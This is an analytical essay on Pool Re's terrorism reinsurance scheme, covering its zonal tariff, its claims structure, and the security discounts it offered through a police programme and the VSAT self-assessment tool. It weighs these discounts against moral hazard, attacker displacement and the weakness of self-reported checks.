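# Pool Re's terrorism reinsurance discounts for security measures, and whether they could work for AI developers

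## How Pool Re covers terrorism damage, and how it set prices before 2015

Pool Reinsurance Company Limited (Pool Re) is a British reinsurer that covers terrorism damage to commercial property. A reinsurer insures other insurers, charging them a premium and paying part of the claims they face. Pool Re is a mutual, owned by the insurers that buy its cover, which are called its members. The UK Treasury backs it with an unlimited guarantee. In a call for evidence about the scheme, HM Treasury (2020) counted about 150 members, which together held more than 95% of the UK commercial property insurance market. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) states that its purpose is to make affordable terrorism insurance available to every business in Great Britain and to protect the taxpayer from the cost of catastrophic attacks.

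Businesses that buy property insurance from a member, the policyholders, deal with that member and not with Pool Re. From 2015, Pool Re tried to reach them by offering a discount for recognised security measures. A government that agreed to reinsure losses caused by AI systems might want to reward careful developers in the same way. Whether that could work depends a good deal on which losses the reinsurer pays and who sees its prices.

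### Why the scheme exists

In April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London, and a year later another badly damaged nearby Bishopsgate. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, which the Treasury says they considered too expensive and too difficult to model. Property insurers rely on reinsurers for their largest claims, so they moved to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, which would have left owners of City office blocks without cover for bomb damage.

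Insurers responded by setting up Pool Re in 1993 as a shared fund, and Parliament passed the Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993, under which the Treasury became reinsurer of last resort. Ministers meant this to be temporary, until the private market recovered. HM Treasury has acknowledged that the private market has since grown a great deal, but the guarantee is still in place more than thirty years later.

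### What happens to a claim

If a bomb damages an office block whose owner has bought terrorism cover from a Pool Re member, the owner claims from that insurer as usual. Pool Re then asks the Treasury to certify the explosion as an act of terrorism, and the Treasury has 21 days to decide. The legal definition covers acts by people connected with an organisation that aims to overthrow or influence a government by force or violence. On its face, this excludes an attacker with no tie to any organisation.

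If the Treasury refuses to certify an event as terrorism, Pool Re can take the dispute to a tribunal. Under HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), the contract that sets out the guarantee, the tribunal consists of two security-cleared barristers and a retired senior judge, and it can hear secret evidence from one side without the other present. The property owner should still be covered in the meantime. An event that fails certification is not terrorism for insurance purposes, so the terrorism exclusion in the ordinary property policy does not apply.

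Once the Treasury has certified the attack, the member pays its policyholders and recovers from Pool Re any losses above its retention, the amount it must bear itself. Pool Re's Scheme Guide, the members' handbook for the rules in force since April 2025, gives the example of a member with a retention of £7.5 million for conventional attacks and £14.6 million of property damage claims from a single attack. The member bears £7.5 million and Pool Re pays the other £7.1 million. The retention is a ceiling for the whole year, so if a second bomb went off later that year, Pool Re would pay for all of the damage. A separate retention, £5 million in the example, applies to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. Pool Re has to refer any loss above £10 million to the Treasury for approval before the member can proceed.

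Before April 2025 there were two ceilings, one for each event and one for the year. Pool Re set both for the industry as a whole and divided them among members according to the premium each had paid. In 2020 they stood at £250 million and £410 million, so a member that paid 3% of the scheme's premiums would have carried £7.5 million of any one attack. Both had risen steeply since 2014, when they were £100 million and £200 million. (HM Treasury gives the 2014 figures in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since a yearly ceiling below the ceiling for one event would make no sense.)

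Above the retentions the money comes from several places in a fixed order. In 2020 it ran as follows.

| Order | Source of money | Size in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members' retentions | £250 million per event, £410 million per year |
| 2 | First slice of Pool Re's own fund | £0.5 billion |
| 3 | Reinsurance that Pool Re buys for itself, and a bond whose investors lose money after a large attack | £2.4 billion of reinsurance, with the bond beside its lowest part |
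| 4 | The rest of Pool Re's fund | Over £6 billion including the first slice |
| 5 | Premiums already paid to the Treasury, which it holds to Pool Re's credit | About £1 billion |
| 6 | Treasury loan | No limit |

According to HM Treasury, Pool Re could absorb losses of up to £10 billion before it needed the guarantee, and it covered more than £2 trillion of property. No attack has caused losses close to £10 billion. According to Pool Re's *Our Unique Membership Scheme*, from about 2022, the company had by then paid more than £1.25 billion in claims, adjusted for inflation, over 17 attacks, and had never used the guarantee.

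Pool Re describes the guarantee as an uncapped credit facility that it would repay out of future premiums, so that in the long run the taxpayer pays nothing. The repayment terms in the contract are slightly weaker than this. The Treasury is due half of all the premiums Pool Re receives, plus an amount equal to 25% of its annual profit in years when it pays members a dividend. If the Treasury has paid out more than it has taken in, Pool Re owes it the difference, with interest. But the Treasury can demand payment only while Pool Re has a surplus, which the contract defines as retained funds of more than £1 billion after certain adjustments. After an attack large enough to empty the fund, Pool Re would have to rebuild it from premiums before the Treasury received any money, which could take many years. It is therefore reasonable to expect that moderate losses would cost the taxpayer nothing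 in the long run, but this is much less certain for an enormous loss.

### What the cover leaves out

In 1993 Pool Re covered only damage from fire and explosion. It extended its cover in 2003 to nearly all causes, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and in 2018 to physical damage from terrorist cyberattacks. It covers buildings, their contents and the income a business loses while it can't use its premises. The cover applies in England, Wales and Scotland and excludes households and war. For cyberattacks, it also excludes losses of money and data.

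Pool Re also leaves out bodily injury. It covers damage to buildings and interrupted trade, so an attack with knives or a van can kill many people and cost it very little. *Pool Re broadens its reach*, a 2018 briefing by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, describes how traders around Borough Market lost revenue after the London Bridge attack of 2017 but could not claim for it, because their policies applied only when there was physical damage. Since 2019 Pool Re has reinsured up to three months of some losses of this kind, where the police close off access to premises or customers stay away from a business within a mile of an attack.

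This is a problem for anyone who wants to use insurance to encourage security. A guard or barrier that saves lives may be worth a great deal to the public but barely reduce Pool Re's claims. A discount based strictly on those claims would reward blast-resistant glass far more than first-aid training.

### Two rules against picking and choosing

Any insurer that charges many people the same price is exposed to adverse selection, where those at highest risk tend to buy the most cover. Pool Re has used two rules since 1993 to limit this.

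The first, "cede all business", requires an insurer that joins to pass on to Pool Re every eligible terrorism risk it writes. It cannot keep the warehouses in Devon and send Pool Re only the towers in the City of London. The second, "all or nothing", requires a policyholder to insure all of its eligible property against terrorism or none of it. A retailer with forty shops cannot buy terrorism cover for its Oxford Street branch alone. If a member learns that a policyholder is breaking this rule and does not intend to stop, Pool Re requires the member to end the terrorism cover as soon as it practicably can. Members must also offer terrorism cover to any property client who asks for it, however exposed the site.

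HM Treasury credits the rules with spreading risk across the country, and says that without them the basis for pricing would need to be reconsidered. The rules stop a business from choosing which of its properties to cover, but terrorism cover is voluntary, so a business that considers itself safe can buy none. Many evidently have none. In 2020 the Treasury reported industry estimates that only a very small proportion of small and medium-sized firms had terrorism cover.

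### A price by postcode

Until April 2025, Pool Re charged for each building separately, using a schedule of rates called the tariff. The member looked up which of four zones the building's postcode was in and multiplied the sum insured by that zone's rate. If the policy also covered business interruption, the member multiplied the sum insured for that by a second rate, which was the same in every zone. In April 2025, Pool Re moved to a single annual premium for each member's whole portfolio.

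Airmic's *Terrorism Insurance Review* (2013), published by an association of corporate insurance buyers, records the rates as they stood in June 2013:

| Cover | Rate on the sum insured |
|---|---|
| Zone A, central London | 0.03% |
| Zone B, inner London, other central business districts and the Channel Tunnel | 0.03% |
| Zone C, the rest of England except Devon and Cornwall | 0.006% |
| Zone D, the rest of Great Britain | 0.006% |
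| Business interruption, all zones | 0.021% |

An insurer that was a member therefore paid Pool Re a premium of £7,500 a year for a central London office with £25 million of property insured, and £1,500 for the same office in a Zone C market town.

The zonal tariff would have charged £7,500 for each of two such offices standing side by side in Zone A, even if one had bollards to keep vehicles away from the walls, laminated glass and guards who checked bags, and the other had none of these. It took account of a building's location and value, but not of how well its owner had protected it. An owner who installed bollards got none of the money back through this premium, although the pool stood to save if a bomb went off further from the wall. Economists call the general problem moral hazard: people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. It is hard to say how much this mattered here,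 since owners have other reasons to protect a building, starting with the safety of the people inside.

The tariff did include some discounts. Willis Towers Watson lists one of 80% from April 2018, and 90% before that, for assets such as pipelines, pylons and railway track, and one of 6% for policyholders that agreed to bear at least the first £1 million of a loss. But the first depended on the type of property, and the second on how the parties split the loss.

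Pool Re set its flat price without a detailed assessment of terrorism risk, so the price does not show that it judged security to make no difference. Pool Re's *Protecting the future* (2022), a consultation with members on reform, explains that the tariff's designers made a simplified comparison with the risks of fire and explosion, and drew the zones on the assumption that the IRA was mainly interested in London and other urban centres. It calls this method "finger in the air". Pool Re changed the rates many times afterwards, but it had no model to guide the changes until 2015, and by then many insurers had built the four zones into their computer systems. Without a model, Pool Re could not estimate how much riskier Leeds was than Lincoln, or how much a security measure such as a row of bollards reduced the risk.

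In 2015 Pool Re kept the zones but began using modelling to adjust the rates. Insurance Journal (2020) reported a cut in the standard business interruption rate from 0.019% to 0.017%. Insurance Journal (2022) reported a much larger reduction in October 2022, of about 20% outside central London and possibly more than 30% in many non-urban areas.

### Who felt the tariff

All these figures are what members paid to Pool Re. Pool Re's rules let members charge policyholders more or less than the tariff, so a cut in the tariff reached a policyholder only if the member chose to pass it on. The pass-through is the share of the cut that reaches the policyholder.

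In practice, insurers probably did pass most of it on to their customers. Willis Towers Watson told its clients that insurers tended to charge the tariff premium plus a small loading for the risk they kept themselves. Pool Re's *Members Note*, which explains the 2025 reform, also says that the tariff had largely determined the price of commercial terrorism cover in the UK since the scheme began. These are the impressions of people who knew the market well, and neither document measures the share passed on. But they are plausible, because an insurer with no terrorism model of its own had little else to base its prices on.

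The sums were small for a single building, though. At the 2013 rates, each percentage point off the tariff for that £25 million office in Zone A was worth £75 a year, and the owner got less than that if the insurer kept some of it.

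## The first discount, 2.5% for crowded places, 2015 to 2017

On 13 May 2015 Pool Re announced the loss mitigation credit, a discount for busy public sites that worked with the police on their security. The discount was up to 2.5% of the premium, according to *Pool Re introduces reduced premium incentive* (Messenger, 2015). Pool Re's partner was the National Counter Terrorism Security Office (NaCTSO), the police unit that advises businesses on protecting themselves against attack.

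Accounts of the starting date differ. Insurance Insider's *Pool Re begins discounts for good risk management* dates the scheme's start to 15 June 2015, the day a NaCTSO officer briefed the insurance industry in London. But the National Police Chiefs' Council, or NPCC (2015), said in its launch statement that businesses could apply only from October, so no site can have received the discount before then.

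### What a site had to do

According to Insurance Post's *Pool Re unveils loss mitigation credit*, the credit was for site owners and operators who took part in the Crowded Places Programme. This was a branch of the government's counter-terrorism strategy through which police helped venues that were open to the public. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) gave shopping centres, hotels, pubs, sports stadia and cinemas as examples. A warehouse full of expensive machinery did not fit the description, even if an attack on it would have cost Pool Re a lot.

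About 170 counter-terrorism security advisers, based in local police forces, advised owners on how to detect or deter an attack and how to limit the harm from one. In 2014 NaCTSO had introduced an assessment tool, Protective Security Improvement Activity (PSIA), that sites could use to review and improve their security. NPCC credited PSIA with making the discount possible, because it gave the police one national method that others could audit. Insurers could then rely on a police process instead of judging for themselves whether a cinema, for example, was well protected.

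It is less clear what a site had to achieve. NPCC said eligible sites were "actively engaged" in the programme and putting security improvements in place, but named no score or list of measures. Read literally, this favours a poorly protected stadium that is improving over one that has been well protected for years. An insurer would normally care about how secure a site is, not whether it is improving. The test had moved towards the level of security by about 2024, when a Pool Re consultant explained in City Security Magazine's *POOL Re* that the discount followed from a low risk rating.

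Insurance Post's *Pool Re to encourage non-members to offer mitigation credit*, published the day after the London briefing, gave a figure of 800 businesses in connection with the October start. Nobody could have applied yet, so the figure cannot be the number of discounts granted. It may refer to participants in the Crowded Places Programme, since NPCC said advisers were already working at "hundreds of sites", but this is a guess.

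Taking part did not guarantee a cheaper policy either. Pool Re's members set their own prices to policyholders, and Intelligent Insurer described the credit as something for members "to be considered". Even a large site stood to gain little. At the 2013 tariff rates, a member paid Pool Re £30,000 a year for a central London shopping centre with £100 million of property insured. A 2.5% credit took £750 off that, which would not pay one guard for a month. For the same centre in a Zone C town, the saving was £150. The British Insurance Brokers' Association's *Terrorism Insurance Guide* (2022) gives £30 as Pool Re's charge for a small business outside the more expensive zones with £500,000 of property insured, so the credit for a small pub would be about 75p.

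### How large a fair discount would be

The economic case for a credit starts from moral hazard. Suppose an attack on a shopping centre would cost the insurer £20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. The insured loss then averages £2,000 a year over the very long run. Stronger glass that cut the damage by a quarter would save an average of £500 a year, so it would be worth buying at £400 a year. But a fully insured owner who pays a flat rate would spend the £400 and save nothing, because the premium would not fall.

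Setting the premium in proportion to the expected loss solves this. If the insurer charges a fixed multiple *k* of the expected insured loss *E*, a measure that removes a share *m* of that loss lowers the premium from *kE* to *k*(1 − *m*)*E*. The fair discount is therefore *m*, which is 25% for the glass. A 2.5% discount is fair for measures that remove one fortieth of the expected insured loss. If the police advice did any real good to the building, it should have removed more than that.

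Actual premiums also include costs that do not fall when a site becomes safer. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) gives the price of a pound of cover as *p* + α, where *p* is the probability of loss and α is the cost of administration, capital and similar items. A measure that cuts *p* by a share *m* then earns a discount of only *mp*/(*p* + α). If expected claims made up half the premium, a 2.5% discount would match a 5% cut in expected claims.

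The insurer must also be able to check that the owner has taken the measure. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) argue that fair premiums lead a cautious firm to buy protection whenever it costs less than the loss it prevents, provided the insurer controls moral hazard through the contract or by inspection. PSIA could serve as the inspection. They add that this holds for a firm "operating in isolation", but a building under threat of terrorism is not isolated.

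### Estimating the saving

Car insurers can compare thousands of thefts from cars with and without alarms, but Pool Re had very few claims to compare. In a presentation to an advisory committee in Washington, Pool Re (2017) counted 13 certified events since 1993, which had cost £635 million at the prices of the time. Eight of them, all between 1993 and 1996, accounted for 95% of that cost. The other five, over the following two decades, cost about £32 million and were far too few to show whether protected buildings fared better.

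If stronger glass cuts the damage from any bomb by a quarter, the fair discount is 25% whether bombs are common or rare, because the probability of an attack cancels out. Engineers can estimate such reductions without knowing when the next attack will come.

Most security measures work against only some kinds of attack. Barriers stop a van but not a drone, so their value depends on how likely each method is. In the BIBA guide, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, Steve Coates, contrasted the guns, bombs and hijackings of 1970 to 2000 with later attacks by knife and vehicle, and suggested that drones and cyberattacks might follow. A discount based on the last decade's attack methods could be badly wrong for the next decade.

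### Attackers who choose another target

The American Academy of Actuaries says property owners can do less to reduce terrorism risk than the risk from natural hazards, partly because terrorists can respond to protection at one site by attacking another.

In Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model, a terrorist group with fixed resources divides them among many targets so that the last pound spent on each adds equally to its chance of success. When one owner installs guards or fences, money spent attacking that site achieves less, so the group shifts some of it elsewhere. This lowers the owner's risk but raises everyone else's. Owners ignore the risk they shift to others, so they spend more on protection than is best for society.

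They conclude, surprisingly, that governments may do good by subsidising terrorism insurance, because people with cheap cover protect themselves less. They admit that this encourages moral hazard. On this view, Pool Re's flat tariff had an unintended benefit because it gave owners no reward for security, and the 2015 discount reduced that benefit.

Displacement could make a security measure worth much less to a pool than to an insurer that covers only the protected site. Suppose two similar shopping centres each face a 1% chance of attack in a year. Visible barriers at the first cut its chance to 0.4% but raise the second's to 1.4%. An insurer that covered only the first centre could fairly take 60% off its premium. For a pool that covers both, the two chances now add up to 1.8%, down from 2%, so the pool saves only 20% of what it expected to pay for the first centre. A 60% discount would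 lose the pool money unless it also charged the second centre more.

But this does not rule out a discount. In the model, owners make the right choice for society if they treat the attackers' plans as fixed, as they would with an earthquake, and count only the benefit of making an attack harder to carry out. For a small improvement among identical targets, a pool covering all of them would save the same amount. Such a pool could in principle offer the right discount, though it would have to estimate how many attacks its barriers had only diverted to other targets.

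The argument is also weaker for protection that attackers cannot see. Lakdawalla and Zanjani cite work by the economists Ayres and Levitt on Lojack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had it and seemed to steal fewer cars overall, so each buyer also protected other owners. Staff training and evacuation plans, unlike bollards, are fairly hard to see from the street. Owners have too little reason to pay for hidden measures that deter attacks on everybody, so a discount makes most sense for those measures.

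This argument is theoretical. Lakdawalla and Zanjani did not measure how often attackers change targets, and they assume that protection does not change a terrorist group's total resources. If better security discouraged the group's funders, other sites might become safer too.

### Neighbours who share the danger

Kunreuther and Heal studied a case in which one party's protection helps others. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen. In their example, an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 because of its own bags. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 10% chance that a dangerous bag arrives from it. Screening costs 185. The expected costs are as follows.

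| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | 185 each | 285 for Airline 1, 200 for Airline 2 |
| Airline 1 does not screen | 200 for Airline 1, 285 for Airline 2 | 280 each |

Screening is cheaper than doing nothing if the other airline screens (185 against 200), but slightly more expensive if it does not (285 against 280). Both airlines may therefore stay unprotected at a cost of 280 each, when screening by both would reduce that to 185. Screening is worth 200 to an airline if the other also screens, but only 180 if it does not, because a bomb from elsewhere could still destroy the plane.

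A building's risk can depend on security at neighbouring sites. A van bomb outside one office can break the windows of the next, and barriers at the end of a street protect every owner on it. Pool Re's tariff gave no owner credit for this shared protection, and the 2015 discount went only to the site that had joined the programme.

Separate insurers would not fix the problem. If the other airline remained unprotected, an insurer covering one airline could fairly cut its premium by only 180, less than the 185 that screening costs. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering both could require both to screen and take 200 off each premium. Lakdawalla and Talley found that the ideal liability rules for damages after an attack would look too strange for courts to adopt, and similarly suggested that a mutual public insurance pool for potential targets might encourage precautions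 better.

Pool Re came close to being such an insurer, because its members held most of the commercial property market and had to pass all their terrorism business to it. But it lacked the other half of the remedy, a way to make neighbouring buildings take part. The credit rewarded individual sites that volunteered, and their neighbours might not even have terrorism cover.

The two models give opposite results because each leaves out the effect the other studies. Kunreuther and Heal hold the chance of attack fixed, so attackers never switch to a softer target. Lakdawalla and Zanjani leave out shared protection, such as a camera that watches a whole neighbourhood. In practice, a row of bollards may keep a van away from the whole street and also send its driver to another one. Whether the neighbours gain on balance depends on the site, and a flat 2.5% discount could not reflect that.

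### Protecting people, insuring buildings

The fair discount depends on insured loss, and Pool Re insured property and lost trade. But the police chose sites for the Crowded Places Programme with the potential for mass casualties in mind. UK government guidance for shopping centres, since withdrawn, warned that such places gave attackers that potential.

The attacks of 2017 showed how wide the gap was. Pool Re (2019) noted that all four Islamist attacks in Britain that year struck crowded places and were timed to cause the most casualties. The attack at London Bridge and Borough Market killed eight people. According to BIBA, police closed the area for ten days, and more than 150 businesses suffered, at a cost of over £2 million to local employers. Most of that loss fell outside Pool Re's cover at the time. By comparison, Pool Re's largest claim was the £262 million it had paid for the Bishopsgate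 bomb of 1993.

Pool Re told the Washington committee in June 2017 that terrorism insurance designed around property damage had not kept pace with attackers who mainly wanted to kill people. After the Westminster attack that March, it had received five notices of claims for trade interrupted without damage, which neither Pool Re nor the private market covered. So the fair discount on a Pool Re premium for measures against the kind of attack that most worried the police was often close to zero. Some measures did protect both people and property, since a barrier that stops a van from reaching a crowd also keeps a van bomb away from the walls.

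### The credit as public policy

One can reply that the discount was never meant to match claims. Insurance Times' *Businesses that own busy public sites have been promised better insurance deals* reported that the Home Office, the Treasury and the police devised the scheme together and agreed it with Pool Re. The security minister, John Hayes, presented it as a reward for owners who act responsibly "to keep the public safe". If a discount persuades a stadium to train its stewards, the public gains even if Pool Re's claims stay the same, so the state has good reason to help pay. It did help pay, because Pool Re passed half of its premiums to the Treasury. The £750 discount for that London shopping centre therefore reduced public income by £375.

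A small subsidy can be enough when a firm is already close to investing in security. In the airline example, screening costs 185 and is worth 180 to an airline if the other airline doesn't screen. A subsidy of just over 5, less than 3% of the cost, would make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline did, and both would end up protected. But the loss mitigation credit was 2.5% of the premium, not of the cost of security, and a saving of £150 can have persuaded few owners to install barriers. If the credit worked, it more plausibly did so by giving brokers and insurers a reason to mention the police programme to their clients.

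If the credit is treated as public policy, its size should depend on the lives it might save, and it should reach the places where people gather whether or not they have terrorism insurance. The credit could not reach a pub without terrorism cover, because the pub had no premium to reduce. According to BIBA, under 3% of small and medium-sized firms had any terrorism cover.

Insurance Post reported in June 2015 that Pool Re also hoped insurers outside the pool would offer the 2.5% discount. Those insurers bore their own losses and had no public duty to promote security. They would have had a commercial reason to match the discount if they thought the measures reduced their claims or feared losing customers by not matching it.

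By June 2017 Pool Re wanted to go beyond crowded places. It told the Washington committee it planned to develop a private-sector version of PSIA so that more businesses would take part, and in 2018 it launched an online questionnaire that owners could complete themselves.

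## The self-assessment tool and the rise from 5% to 10%, 2018 to 2024

In February 2018 Pool Re launched the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool (VSAT), an online questionnaire that let businesses earn the loss mitigation credit without going through the police. Pool Re built it with ARL Partners, a London security consultancy. A business answered multiple-choice questions about its own security, and if it scored well enough it received a certificate to send to its insurer. Offices, warehouses and factories could now qualify, as well as the stadia and shopping centres in the police programme.

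### How the discount doubled

Pool Re set the new discount at 5% of the premium and raised it twice.

| Announced | Discount | Start | Reason given for the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 5% | Risks falling due from 1 April 2018 | To encourage businesses to adopt proven security measures |
| January 2020 | 7.5% | No date given | To make users of the tool, and eventually the whole economy, more resilient |
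| May 2022 | 10% | Probably 1 October 2022 | None in the announcement |

Insurance Journal gives the start date for the 5% rate. According to Willis Towers Watson, Pool Re raised the credit for crowded places from 2.5% to 5% at the same time. The two routes continued to earn equal discounts after that. Airmic's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2021) gives 7.5% for each, and City Security Magazine gives 10% for each in about 2024.

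Pool Re raised the discount to 7.5% when it relaunched the tool, according to The Insurer's *Pool Re relaunches VSAT; upgrades premium discount to 7.5%*. Pool Re's chief executive, Julian Enoizi, told Insurance Journal that the January 2020 changes as a whole were meant to cut members' reinsurance costs so that members could pass on the savings.

Pool Re (2022) announced the 10% rate alongside the large tariff cut of that October. It gave no separate date for the discount, but it gave members a new underwriting manual at the same time, and Pool Re's *Note for Members on changes to Scheme Documents* (2024) dates that manual to 1 October 2022. Pool Re (2022) had already told businesses in June that a good score might earn them 10%, in a blog post on the Protect Duty, a planned law that would require public venues to prepare for attacks.

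Pool Re did not say in any of these announcements that VSAT users had made fewer or smaller claims. If 5% was a fair discount in 2018, 10% was fair in 2022 only if a certificate by then indicated twice as large a reduction in expected claims. Pool Re attributed the tariff cut to better modelling, but the only changes to VSAT it mentioned were easier navigation and a better user experience. The original 5% may have been too low, since Pool Re had few claims to base it on. Or Pool Re may have chosen a figure large enough to interest businesses, which would be a reasonable aim for public policy but has little to do with the cost of claims.

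The last rise, from 7.5% to 10%, was also much smaller in pounds than it looks. A business outside central London that would have paid £100,000 before October 2022 saved £7,500 with the 7.5% discount. After a 20% tariff cut, the same business would have paid £80,000, and the 10% discount saved it £8,000. In rural areas where the tariff fell by 30%, the 10% discount saved it £7,000, less than the old discount had. The tariff cut itself saved the business £20,000 or £30,000, whether or not it had any security measures.

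### What the questionnaire covered

VSAT was free to use, but to get the discount, a policyholder needed at least £50 million of insured property, and homes could not make up most of it. Pool Re applied the threshold to the whole portfolio, so a chain of forty shops worth £1.5 million each could qualify.

A Pool Re leaflet from about 2022 sets out the process. The business checked that it was eligible, gathered the information it needed, created an assessment online and appointed a "risk assessor". The leaflet lists no qualifications for the assessor, so a company could presumably choose its own security manager. It could also have an agent do the work. In a testimonial on the web page for Pool Re's *vulnerability self-assessment tool* (VSAT), the property managers JLL describe using it to assess the portfolio of one of their largest landlord clients.

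The assessment had five categories of 10 to 35 questions each, or 50 to 175 questions in total. Pool Re's *Counter-terrorism security for business premises* (2022), a guide written with ARL to accompany the tool, shows the kind of practice Pool Re wanted.

| Category | Examples of good practice in the guide |
|---|---|
| Physical security | A perimeter without gaps; camera recordings kept for at least 31 days |
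| Personnel security | Recovering passes, keys and access codes when someone leaves |
| IT infrastructure and information security | Different passwords for different accounts; testing backups by restoring them to another computer |
| Good housekeeping | Prompt repairs; an up-to-date list of approved contractors |
| Risk management and emergency procedures | A terrorism risk assessment reviewed every year; rehearsed plans for evacuation and lockdown |

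The leaflet lists these five categories but then refers readers to a guide to "the six categories". The guide has six chapters, and the extra one, on corporate profile, covers whether a company might attract extremists or protesters and whether it keeps chemicals that a bomb-maker could use. But the guide's list of the "five main disciplines" contained within VSAT doesn't include corporate profile, so five is the right number for the 2022 tool. An earlier version may have had a sixth set of questions, since the chapter on corporate profile ends by referring to "the other sections contained within the assessment".

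Leaving corporate profile out of a reward for good security makes some sense because, as the guide acknowledges, a company often can't do much about who dislikes it. But the tariff didn't account for corporate profile either, so an animal-testing laboratory and a furniture warehouse with the same insured value, in the same zone and with equally good answers, would have paid Pool Re the same premium before and after the discount.

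### From a score to a discount

VSAT's software marked the answers and produced a report as soon as the business finished. The report rated security as red, amber or green and recommended improvements. In 2018 it gave a colour for each question, according to Willis Towers Watson; the 2022 leaflet describes a colour for each category. Pool Re then converted the colours into a score and used the score to determine whether the business qualified for the credit.

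Pool Re's material for policyholders gives no pass mark. It refers only to a "minimum standard", "benchmark standards" or a business that "scores positively". It also does not explain how the categories counted towards the total, so a company rated green in four categories and red for IT could not have worked out from these documents whether it would pass.

A business that passed received a "certificate of validation", which it sent to its broker or insurer. According to Pool Re's guide, the insurer then assesses the report and confirms whether a discount should apply. But according to its web page, a business that meets the standard "will be awarded" 10% off its premium and only has to send in the certificate. By 2022, the discount lasted for three years.

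A business faced no penalty for failing the assessment. The results stayed confidential until the business chose to share them, and Pool Re offered a free call or workshop to discuss them. After making the recommended improvements, the business could retake individual sets of questions.

The single pass mark made the incentive uneven. A company that greatly improved its security but ended up just short of the standard would get no discount, while one that started just below the standard could get the full 10% by training a few receptionists. A company that had always been well above the standard would get 10% without changing anything. A discount that rose gradually with the score would have rewarded the first company too, but Pool Re would have needed some idea of how much each improvement reduced claims.

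Businesses also could not combine security discounts. A shopping centre that passed both VSAT and the police assessment still got only one credit, worth up to 5% in 2018 according to Willis Towers Watson. Without this rule, the centre could have claimed twice for the same guards and cameras. Pool Re also refused the credit on any asset that already had another discount. For example, a water company might get 5% off the premium for its offices, but not for its reservoirs, which already had 80% off.

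Pool Re sometimes gave much larger discounts for limiting the size of a claim than for good security. Airmic mentions a large infrastructure business that received 30% off because its policy capped what it could claim, at a time when good security earned 7.5%. One likely reason is that a cap is much easier to price. If a policy pays no more than £250 million, Pool Re knows its maximum loss on that policy without an inspection. The savings from a lockdown plan are much harder to estimate, and the plan may not work during an attack.

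### Cyber security

VSAT came into use on 1 April 2018, the same day that Pool Re extended its cover to terrorist cyberattacks, as Business Insurance reported. Until then Pool Re had excluded all damage caused by hacking. According to Pool Re, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies had researched the danger with the Treasury, and they agreed that terrorists might be able to cause damage remotely.

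The new cover was narrow. If a hacker working for a terrorist group overrode the controls of a factory furnace and started a fire, Pool Re would cover the damage and the lost production, provided the Treasury certified the attack as terrorism. If the same hacker instead locked the factory's customer records and stopped sales, Pool Re would pay nothing, because the attack had not damaged physical property. The cover also applied only to listed causes of damage, such as fire, and excluded state-sponsored attacks.

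It was not clear that terrorists could carry out such an attack. In BIBA's guide, Steve Coates of Pool Re cited Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and a 2014 attack on a German steel mill. He said these may not have been terrorism, and thought terrorists probably lacked the skills at the time but might acquire them.

The IT chapter in the guide to VSAT is 28 pages long, about a quarter of the guide. Much of it is sensible advice for any office, such as how to recognise a fraudulent email, how to store personal data and why staff should not share passwords. This advice mostly prevents losses of money and data, which Pool Re did not cover. None of the chapter's thirteen topics is specifically about industrial control systems, the computers that run furnaces and pumps, although an attack on those was the most obvious way to cause the damage that Pool Re had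 just agreed to insure.

Some of the general measures would still help, because firewalls and strict limits on administrator accounts make it harder to reach any machine on the network, including one that controls a boiler. IT security can also make a conventional attack harder, for instance by protecting building plans or the system that opens the doors. But for most offices, better answers to the IT questions probably did little to reduce Pool Re's expected claims, even though they counted towards the same 10% discount.

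Pool Re appears never to have offered a discount for cyber security alone. Willis Towers Watson's 2018 list of discounts includes none, and later sources give only two routes to the credit, VSAT and the police programme. Part of the explanation is that Pool Re added cyber damage to every standard policy at no extra premium, so there was no separate cyber price to reduce. In early 2019 it published a guide to reducing cyber risk, which businesses could follow for their own benefit.

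### How much a certificate proved

VSAT's obvious weakness is that businesses rated their own security and could save money by rating it generously. Pool Re's leaflet, guide and web page describe no site visit, document upload or later audit. Businesses received the report as soon as they answered the last question, so nobody can have inspected the premises before they knew the result. Someone may have asked questions before issuing the certificate, but Pool Re did not mention any such questions to the businesses it invited to apply.

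Secured by Design, a police scheme, approved VSAT, and Airmic described the tool as "police-approved". The approval covered only the questionnaire, so it gave an insurer no evidence that a particular company had answered truthfully. Pool Re's guide mentions an alarm-signalling system with the same approval, BT's Redcare. A shop that installs Redcare has an approved alarm, but that doesn't mean the police have inspected the shop.

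The police route offered more assurance, because it involved an adviser from outside the business and others could audit the method. Yet Pool Re gave both routes the same discount. Suppose meeting the standard cuts expected claims by 15%. If every certificate is accurate, a 10% discount leaves Pool Re slightly better off. If only half are accurate, and the other businesses are no safer than average, average claims from certificate holders fall by only 7.5%, and the discount costs more than it saves. So a self-reported score should earn a smaller discount than an inspected one, unless Pool Re has reason to think the answers are reliable.

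If the insurer assessed the report as the guide describes, it was the one party that could have checked. But it had little reason to be strict. The credit reduced what it paid to Pool Re, and refusing the credit would annoy a large customer. If the certificate was wrong and a bomb went off, the insurer's share of the loss was limited by its retention. The credit would also have made the retention slightly smaller, since it depended on the premium the insurer paid. Members owned Pool Re jointly, so they shared the cost of bad certificates, but each member's share was small.

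The discount could also outlast the security measures it rewarded. The guide advises businesses to review their terrorism risk assessment every year and to rehearse their search plans at least as often, because people leave and buildings change. But the certificate earned a discount for three years, so a company could answer truthfully in 2022, stop training its staff in 2023 and keep the full 10% until 2025. Pool Re encouraged businesses to return to the tool to monitor their progress, but its leaflet does not make this a condition of keeping the discount.

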